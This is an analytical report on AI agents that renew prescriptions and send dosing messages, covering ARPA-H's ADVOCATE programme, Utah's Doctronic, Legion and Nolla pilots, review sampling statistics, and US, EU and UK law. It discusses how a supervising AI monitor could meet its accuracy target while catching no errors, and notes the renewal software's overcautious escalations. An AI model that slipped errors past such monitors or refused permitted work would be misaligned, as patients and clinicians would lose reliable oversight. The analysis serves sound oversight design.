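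Trials of remote monitoring suggest that how a service responds to an alert matters more than the alert itself. Kim and colleagues contrast two heart failure trials. In Tele-HF, patients reported their condition by telephone every day, but the service had no set response to abnormal reports, and the trial found no significant benefit. In TIM-HF2, physicians were on duty day and night and could change patients' drugs, and deaths fell by 30%. The trials differed in other ways too, so staffing may not fully explain the different results. Sentinel's sensitivity, however high, does not show whether anyone would have reached those patients in time.

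### ADVOCATE's patient-facing and supervising agents

ADVOCATE is an attempt to build many of these safeguards into a working service. A clinician will prescribe an AI agent to a patient with heart failure or a recent heart attack. The agent will talk to the patient, read health records and data from wearable devices, and change some prescriptions itself. A second agent will monitor both the patient's messages and the first agent's answers, and either let an action proceed or send it to a clinician. ARPA-H wants to stop requiring clinicians to approve every output in advance, but participating health systems must still require their approval in high-risk situations.

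By the end of the second year, the patient-facing agent should triage appropriately more than 95% of the time and make serious errors less than 3% of the time. The error target is loose for treatment messages. If it means fewer than 3 in every 100 messages, a service sending 10,000 messages a month could meet it while making almost 300 serious errors, which would reach patients unless the supervisor stopped them.

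The supervisor's target is to assess the first agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. This could also mislead, because a supervisor could meet the target without catching any errors. If 30 of 1,000 messages contained a serious error, a supervisor that approved everything would be right about the other 970, or 97%. The evaluators should therefore report the share of serious errors that the supervisor catches and how many good messages it blocks.

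By mid-September 2026 ARPA-H had chosen Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc to build the patient-facing agents. It has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the $62.7 million programme, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Stanford's team, which is building the supervisor, plans to filter out unusual outputs, screen them with rules, and have an auditing agent investigate in depth and explain its judgement of each claim. If the auditing agent sees only what the earlier stages flag, it could miss a wrong dose that looks ordinary, like a second drug for Joan.

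Kaiser Permanente and a consortium led by Duke University will test the agents in practice. Kaiser plans to run them first in *shadow mode*, where their recommendations don't affect patients, and then in randomised trials. Duke's consortium includes five health systems with large rural populations, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*. The consortium's technical lead, the cardiologist Manesh Patel, says AI in medicine is very promising but has little evidence behind it.

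The programme is still in its first year of development. The first formal evaluation, after nine months, will use simulated patients, and a later one will compare the agents with cardiologists. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. After that, in the programme's final 15 months, health systems will randomise patients to the agents or usual care and compare hospital admissions, deaths and serious adverse events. Results on patients' health are therefore unlikely before 2029.

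## Reducing clinician review in stages: prescription pilots in Utah

ADVOCATE's agents are still in development, but people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system since January 2026. Doctronic, the company that runs the system, has an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which manages a *regulatory sandbox*. In this programme, the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against a company for a limited time, so that officials can see how a new product performs before anyone changes the law. For Doctronic, the state has set aside rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but federal law, including medical device law, still applies.

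A renewal is a simpler decision than a titration step because the drug and dose stay the same. It is still a treatment recommendation, and it can be wrong, for instance if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription. Utah's pilots are the clearest example so far of a plan for clinicians to move from reviewing renewals before they are sent, to reviewing them afterward, and then to reviewing only a sample.

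### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps. A patient creates an account, verifies her identity through an outside company, and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name is hers. It then searches Surescripts, a US network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

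Otherwise the chatbot interviews the patient. It asks how she takes the drug, what it is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. An approved renewal goes to her pharmacy labeled as the work of an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

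Joan's amlodipine is on the list of permitted drugs. If she photographed her old bottle of 5 mg tablets, the software would find the later order for 10 mg and escalate to a clinician, who might learn that she had gone back to one tablet. If she had since collected a bottle of 10 mg tablets and was cutting them in half, the photograph would match the database, and the software would have to rely on her answer about how much she takes.

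The list contains 192 drugs, from allergy tablets to blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injections, so Marcus could not renew his insulin. The software may not start a drug or change a dose, and patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician. The state later removed flecainide (for irregular heart rhythms) and a headache medicine that contains butalbital from the list.

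### Three stages of review

In the agreement's three stages, clinicians review renewals before they are sent, then review every renewal afterward, and finally review only a sample. From the second stage on, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy. Utah has also used this sequence for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health, which prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne.

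| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start or renew topical acne treatments |
| Review before sending | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every decision | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, checked daily |
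| Sampled review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Published accounts of the Doctronic stages conflict, partly because the rules changed. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug category. The signed agreement, however, set a single total of 250 patients. The state has since switched to counting by group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to the second stage.

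The second stage has caused similar confusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case for the next 1,000 patients. The health law professor Michelle Mello reads the agreement the same way in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. A 10% check would leave 900 of those 1,000 patients without review.

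About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in the first stage. The original agreement covered October 2025 to October 2026, and the state says the office must decide on any continuation. An article from November still describes the service as open to patients. It is unclear whether any group of drugs has moved to the second stage.

The first stage could be very long because reviews are counted separately for each drug group. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If these are the groups, doctors must review at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per group, before all nine can advance. The software completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months, enough for at most two groups to reach 250. At that pace, the first stage would take almost three years, which is about the longest the state allows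 a pilot to run.

### What Legion's thresholds allow

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but it doesn't set a minimum for the company to reach. Legion's software must win physicians' agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

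Setting the threshold in advance prevents the company and the state from deciding afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. But 250 cases are too few to measure an agreement rate near 98% precisely. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 4%, and software with a true rate of 3% would still have a 13% chance of passing the first stage. The second stage is stricter, since nine disagreements in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of at most about 1.7%.

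Legion also has an easier task than Doctronic. Its software can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must escalate any case with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The physicians mostly judge the simpler cases that remain, so a high agreement rate shows little about how the software would handle harder ones.

Nolla's pilot allows more than either, because its software makes the first treatment decision. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from pre-approved treatments. It accepts only adults, excludes severe acne and doesn't offer oral drugs. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases.

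Prior review of only 100 patients would be a weak test for most new prescriptions. If none of the 100 had a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. This schedule would be reckless for insulin, but it is more defensible for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm and which a patient can stop using the next day if the daily review finds a mistake.

Utah announced Nolla's pilot in October 2026 along with two others, August AI's for prescription renewals and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor physiotherapy. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was also bringing in outside evaluators.

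### Why Doctronic has two agreement rates

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

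A second physician then looked at those disputed cases and usually thought that the renewal had been fine. In 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians agreed with the software. Both rates are therefore correct, but they answer different questions. For every 1,000 requests that reached a decision, the results look roughly like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
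| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Software escalated the case | 280 |
| Physician agreed that it needed escalation | 193 |
| Physician thought the software was too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure favors the software because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the 655 renewals that the first one approved, and had questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the software on only about 596 of the 720, or 83%. The 91% figure is fairer because it reflects one physician reviewing one renewal. If escalations also count as decisions, the first physicians agreed with the software about 85% of the time.

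Doctronic would have failed Legion's first threshold by either rate. Its software isn't necessarily worse, because its list of drugs is much broader and its reviewers may have been stricter. In the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair defence of the 91%, but it also raises a doubt about Legion's 98%, because doctors who often disagree with each other shouldn't agree with software almost every time. They might if the cases are very easy, or if they approve whatever the software recommends. The g-AMIE study showed that a high acceptance rate can hide poor review.

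Doctronic's own physicians provided the data, and the company needs good results to move to the next stage. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The escalations are easier to interpret. Physicians thought 31% of them were unnecessary, and the state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A tuned version would make different decisions from the one physicians had reviewed, so their earlier reviews would be weaker evidence of its safety.

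### The figures from October

On 22 October 2026 the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the report. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the software completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both physicians disagreed with the software. Ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the data for the state.

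The software thus completed at most 26% of requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The most likely explanation is that the 26% is a share of all requests, while the 72% leaves out those that never reached a decision because the patient asked for a drug that isn't on the list, failed the identity check or gave up halfway. If so, the pilot has so far helped a much smaller share of the people who tried it than the May results suggested.

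The 13 flagged renewals may also contradict the 97% figure less than they seem to. If neither physician agrees in 3% of cases, there would be 18 such disagreements in 600 renewals. The 13 cases are more than 2% of the completed renewals, and the rate would be higher if the physicians reviewed only some of them.

In the first stage, a physician who disagrees can stop the renewal, so a flag doesn't mean that a patient was harmed. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. The flags are more useful for estimating what would happen without that physician. If two doctors would judge 2% of renewals unsafe, a service that issued 10,000 a year without physician review would send about 200 such renewals to pharmacies. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, so 10,000 renewals is a reasonable assumption if the service succeeds.

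### What 250 cases and a 5% sample can detect

If 250 patients renew a prescription and none has a serious adverse event, the 95% upper limit on the true risk is about 1.2%. If another 1,000 patients also had none, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

Even this overstates what the first stage shows about the software, because physicians have already stopped the renewals they thought unsafe. A clean record therefore reflects both the software and the physicians. The best evidence about the software from this stage is how many renewals physicians stopped and how dangerous those would have been. Patients don't take drugs on the software's decision alone until the second stage.

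Counting each drug group separately makes the first stage more informative. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over nine groups, each would have about 28, and a group with no serious events could still have a true serious-event rate of 10%. But a group can contain drugs with very different risks. The cardiovascular class includes both amlodipine and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that needs blood tests. If only five of its 250 renewals were for sacubitril-valsartan, all five could go well even if the software was wrong about that drug 45% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of cases for each high-risk drug would prevent it from advancing because of good results for safer drugs in its group.

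Counting prescriptions instead of patients has a drawback too. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third drug. Three renewals for one patient are not independent tests, because one wrong answer about her kidneys could affect all three.

Sampling in the third stage is weaker still. Suppose that the software makes ten dangerous errors in a month and physicians review a random 5% of its renewals. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the errors is:

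1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With a 10% sample, the chance of including at least one of the ten errors in a month would be 65%. If the ten errors recurred every month, a 5% sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one within six months, but by then patients would have received about 60 wrong renewals. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If she recognises only a third, as the physicians in the Baltimore–Washington simulation did, the chance of finding at least one in a month with a 5% sample falls to about 15%.

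Doctronic could weight its sample towards risk, as Grow Therapy does, for example by having physicians read every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of allergy tablets. Pharmacists might also catch some errors, since they see the AI label and can question a renewal before the patient gets the drug. But they often can't see recent test results either.

### Agreement is not a health outcome

An agreement rate measures how often a physician would have made the same decision as the software. In Doctronic's pilot, the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that her kidney function had fallen, the software and the physician could agree to renew her blood thinner and both be wrong. The renewal would still count as an agreement even if she had a serious bleed a month later.

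Disagreement doesn't always mean danger either, since a physician may ask for a blood test that turns out normal. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic rated the risk in the cases where its software and physicians had disagreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's web page on the pilot, reports that no case was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. These ratings are more useful than the agreement rate alone, but they are still a reviewer's estimate of what might happen.

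Someone has to follow up with patients to learn what happened to them. Doctronic must tell the state about any adverse outcome it becomes aware of. But if a patient faints and goes to her local hospital, the hospital may not know that an AI system renewed her tablets, and Doctronic may never hear that she fainted. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. The company also plans to use clinical outcomes to train its system, and the same gaps would affect that training.

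A fair assessment of the service would also consider its possible benefits. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their drugs, and the state cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If Doctronic prevents gaps in treatment, it could improve health even if it makes some mistakes. But in the spring the state didn't yet have strong evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

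A useful study would compare missed doses, hospital admissions and deaths between Doctronic's patients and similar people who renewed the same drugs in the usual way. Random assignment would be better still, because people who choose a chatbot may be younger, healthier or less likely to have a doctor.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which licenses the state's physicians, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects, started an interacting drug or no longer need the treatment. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

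"Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," the board's chair, Alan Smith, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He gave the example of a patient who may have been safe on a blood thinner in January but have a stomach ulcer in July.

The state refused a day later in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the usual standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the interview covers the side effects and interactions that worried the board. The state could also change or cancel the pilot if it became unsafe.

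The reply is persuasive about the first stage but does not resolve the board's main concern. The pilot is meant to test whether the physician's approval can be removed, so requiring that approval now is no evidence that the later stages are safe. The board was also right about the process. In its proposal, which is part of the signed agreement, Doctronic promised to share results with the medical board, but nobody had told the board that the pilot existed.

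However, the board compared the software with careful clinical practice, and many ordinary renewals are less careful. A busy doctor may approve a batch of requests without reading the patients' records. The fair comparison is between Doctronic and what its patients would otherwise get, which might be no renewal at all, but neither side had data on this.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. AI specialists can judge whether the software works as designed, but they are poorly placed to decide whether a disagreement about a heart drug is minor.

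The dispute changed the pilots. The board and the state set up a joint working group, which now gives feedback on proposals before the state approves them. The state also began checking Doctronic's data independently and asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. With that many proposals, a shortage of clinicians willing to check them could limit the programme before the technology does. Outside testers found that Doctronic's system was potentially vulnerable to deliberate misuse, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

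### Access to laboratory results and records

Much of the disagreement is about which patient data the software can access. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, diagnoses or doctors' notes. A prescription may still look active a week after a hospital stopped the drug. Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic could read laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

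The chatbot asks whether the patient has had her blood tests. This helps if she hasn't, but a "yes" doesn't reveal the results. A patient on metformin, a common diabetes drug, may remember having blood drawn without knowing that the test showed her kidneys were failing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May sets out three options for addressing the problem. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it had obtained the patient's health record or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians. Under the second, the company would recommend one or the other and record the reason if the patient refused both. The third would change nothing. The office chose the second option.

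It argued that many renewals already happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, based on the pharmacy's own records, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients they have never met. A strict rule could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate and may need the service most.

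The first comparison, with emergency refills by pharmacists, is weak, as the memo partly concedes. An emergency refill gives a patient enough medication until she can reach her doctor, while a 90-day renewal takes the place of contacting the doctor. The pharmacist may also know her. Past test results matter most for long-term conditions, which Doctronic mainly treats.

The concern about access is more serious, but patients without a doctor could have taken the free appointment, so the strict option would have excluded only those who refused it. The memo doesn't estimate how many would. The strict option would also have been less safe than it sounds, because an appointment doesn't by itself produce a kidney test.

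The office also reasoned that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but that is hard to reconcile with its inclusion of sacubitril-valsartan and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose depends on blood tests. The memo also proposes laboratory checks for several other drugs on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the office wanted current test results on file, questions about bleeding before every renewal, and a physician visit after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salt levels, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at 90 days.

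These proposals amount to a strict rule for some drugs and a lenient one for the rest, which is better than any of the three general options. A patient renewing allergy tablets doesn't need a kidney test, but if a drug's safety depends on a recent result, the software should hold the renewal until it has the result and escalate if the patient is about to run out. The state's slides for the medical board later listed improved requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot. The agreement rate could help test whether these requirements work, because some of the physicians who withheld approval had asked for laboratory results, and those requests should become rarer if better records solve the problem.

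## Legal duties and liability for automated treatment messages

Suppose Marcus's fasting glucose has risen again on 18 units of insulin, and the software writes him a message: "Increase your insulin to 20 units tonight." His doctor may approve the message first, or the software may send it straight to his phone. Even if the wording is the same, the doctor's approval can exempt the software from US medical device rules, remove a duty to tell Marcus that AI wrote the message, and shift part of the liability for a wrong dose from the developer to the doctor.

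### When software is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
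2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that sends the new dose directly to Marcus fails the third condition. The fourth condition helps explain why the exemption covers only software for professionals. It depends on a trained reader who can judge the reasoning, and most patients can't do that for an insulin dose. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients, but its guidance gives software that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin as an example of the devices it intends to focus on.

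If the doctor approves the message, the software may be exempt, depending partly on its data. The FDA counts the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device even if only doctors see the result. A single laboratory result is ordinary medical information. Marcus's three finger-prick readings on three mornings fall in between, and the FDA describes a continuum with no exact cut-off. In one FDA example, software that predicts hospital admission from daily heart rate and blood pressure fails only the third and fourth conditions, which suggests that daily readings are acceptable. If so, a developer could turn exempt software into a medical device by connecting it to Marcus's glucose sensor, without changing the dosing rule.

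The FDA used to take a stricter view of software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the main change in January 2026 was that the agency will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This is an enforcement policy, so the FDA could withdraw it without a new law. It may not cover Marcus's message, because his doctor could reasonably add another drug instead of increasing his insulin. A developer who wants the exemption would do better to show the doctor both options.

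Software for urgent decisions still doesn't qualify, because the professional may not have time to check its output. An insulin dose due that night could count as urgent if the draft message reaches the doctor at 9 pm.

The conditions concern what the software is intended to let the doctor do, not whether she actually checks the messages. Whether the software is exempt therefore doesn't depend on whether Marcus's doctor studies each message or approves 50 in ten minutes. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias mostly as a problem of urgent work, but the physicians who missed two thirds of erroneous portal drafts were not handling emergencies.

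A developer can also ask the FDA to authorise messages that no clinician approves. UpDoc did this for its insulin app, which the FDA cleared as a Class II device, the middle of three risk classes. The app requires a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. Federal device law therefore already provides a way to authorise software that sends messages such as "increase your insulin tonight" without a clinician approving each one, at least where a clinician has chosen the dosing rule and its limits.

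### The FDA's position on AI prescribing

The FDA has said little about software that prescribes without such a plan. In July 2026 a spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while prioritising safety. That seems to conflict with UpDoc's claim to have the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model. Both statements may be defensible, because the FDA's summary of the UpDoc decision describes voice and text conversations but does not mention a language model.

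Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission for their system. They regard it as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) welcomes the agency's restraint for the same reason. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) argues instead that the system is a device under the FDA's own guidance. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by Public Citizen, concludes that it "should probably be considered a device".

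Bressman has the better argument, at least for the later stages of the pilot. The FDA regulates the products doctors use, though not doctors' decisions. While a physician approves every renewal, Doctronic can argue that its software is exempt because it only makes recommendations to a professional. Once the software sends renewals to pharmacies by itself, no professional receives a recommendation, so the exemption no longer applies. The FDA's silence isn't an authorisation, and the agency could still act.

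In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible risk scale based on what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The first dimension runs from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under supervision and acting alone. On the second, software that prescribes an antibiotic on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that starts a clot-dissolving drug on its own after a stroke. On this scale, a message telling Marcus to take 20 units directs an action, even if the developer calls it information. The FDA also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such a message less directive. It probably doesn't if Marcus gets the message at bedtime and can't reach his doctor until the surgery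 opens at nine.

The FDA is also considering tests modelled on clinicians' training, with examinations first and then evidence from practice. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), developers would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. This is sensible for treatment messages because many of their dangerous errors start outside the model.

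FDA has only put forward ideas so far. Its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the agency's paper changes no policy and leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The comment period closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of comments were submitted.

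### State control of prescribing

States decide who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs. Whether Marcus's message needs a new prescribing decision depends on what his doctor wrote. If she prescribed insulin with instructions to adjust it up to 40 units, 20 units is within her order. If she prescribed exactly 18 units, someone with prescribing authority must change the order, and in most of the country that must be a human. The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026) reported in June that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine.

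Utah has waived its prescribing rule for Doctronic, but a state can waive only state requirements, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. Federal law overrides state law where they conflict, so if Doctronic's software is a medical device that needs FDA authorisation, an agreement with Utah cannot remove that requirement.

The law is less clear on the drugs themselves. Federal law treats a prescription drug as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and selling a misbranded drug is a crime. States license practitioners, so Utah's waiver may help here, but Public Citizen notes that it is unsettled whether a "practitioner" must be human. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems qualify if their state and the FDA both authorised them. Bressman wrote in April that the bill was still in committee, and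 its existence suggests that the law doesn't clearly allow AI prescribing now.

Other states are considering more permanent arrangements. Idaho's House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766 would create licences for autonomous AI, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws that hinder innovation. Utah's pilot is an unlikely target because it relaxes rules, but state laws that add duties are more likely to be challenged.

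### California's disclosure law and its exemption

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it, along with clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter and throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

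Any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed is also exempt from the notice requirement. If Marcus's doctor approves the new dose, her clinic needn't tell him that AI wrote the text; otherwise, it must. The requirement also doesn't cover a fixed template that ordinary code fills in with "20 units", because that isn't generative AI, so the clinic could send it with no review or notice.

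The exemption from the notice has a reasonable purpose. A doctor who has checked a message takes responsibility for it, whoever wrote the first draft, and patients may stop reading a notice that appears on every message. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to keep clinicians involved. But AB 3030 doesn't specify how carefully the provider must read, and reviewers often miss serious errors. If Marcus's doctor missed a wrong dose, he would receive it with the doctor's apparent endorsement, when he is most likely to trust it, and without a notice to suggest that he compare it with his own readings.

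Evidence on patients' reactions makes the exemption harder to justify. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system. Respondents read replies to invented messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. The researchers varied who had written each reply and what they told respondents about its author. Satisfaction was about 0.3 points higher for the AI replies on a five-point scale. Telling respondents that AI was involved lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points, and more than three quarters were satisfied whatever they had been told.

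A clinic therefore risks little goodwill by disclosing AI use in reviewed messages. However, the survey measured satisfaction with hypothetical replies, and patients can be satisfied with a message that gives the wrong dose. Respondents also made no real treatment decisions, such as whether to inject insulin. A better test would measure whether disclosure helps patients catch more errors and whether it leads them to ignore more correct instructions.

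Texas requires providers to disclose AI use to patients even when a clinician reviews the output, which is a better rule for dose changes than waiving disclosure after review. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's records must review its output and tell the patient that AI was used. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has also required health care providers to disclose AI use in treatment since January 2026. In California, AB 489 has barred AI products since January 2026 from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional.

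### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is a device whether a doctor or a patient reads the output. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for professionals. The software is class IIa by default, IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for Joan's amlodipine might stay in IIa, while insulin dosing belongs in a higher class. An outside body must normally assess products in all three classes before sale.

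AI in a device that needs that outside assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The clinic using it must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every message, so a service could comply with live supervision or a well-run system of escalation. For AI in medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028, under an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Until then, most of the legal duties come from the device rules.

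Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty has no exception for a chatbot whose work a clinician later reviews. It clearly covers a chatbot that asks Marcus about his dinner, but probably not a one-way message that his doctor has edited and signed, because he is then dealing with her.

Data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, especially when they use health data, and a new insulin dose could well qualify. Regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful, so the restriction may still apply if a doctor approves everything automatically. Of all the rules on Marcus's message, this one comes closest to addressing how well the doctor reviewed it.

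The United Kingdom has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates treatment software as a medical device, and UK data protection law restricts significant automated decisions that lack meaningful human involvement. Medicines law allows only specified human professionals to prescribe, so software can adjust a dose only under an arrangement that one of them has authorised.

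### Who answers for a wrong dose

Suppose a software fault changes the 20 units to 28. Marcus injects them, has severe low blood sugar overnight and wakes up in hospital. In the United States, he could sue for negligence. He would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and so caused the harm. He could also claim that the software was a defective product, although American courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product.

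| Party | If the doctor approved 28 units | If no clinician saw the message |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can argue that she should have caught the error | Has no reviewer to blame |
| Named prescriber | Is exposed for approving an unusual increase | Answers mainly for her choice of patient, dosing rule and limits |
| Health organisation | Usually answers for a doctor it employs, and perhaps for giving her too little time | Answers for choosing, setting up and monitoring the software |
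| Pharmacy | Is unlikely to be liable, because Marcus already had the insulin | Is in the same position |
| Patient | May share the blame if he entered a false reading | May share it, but had nobody to question the dose for him |

The pharmacy's position would change if the software had sent it a new prescription, because pharmacists have their own duty to question an obviously dangerous order.

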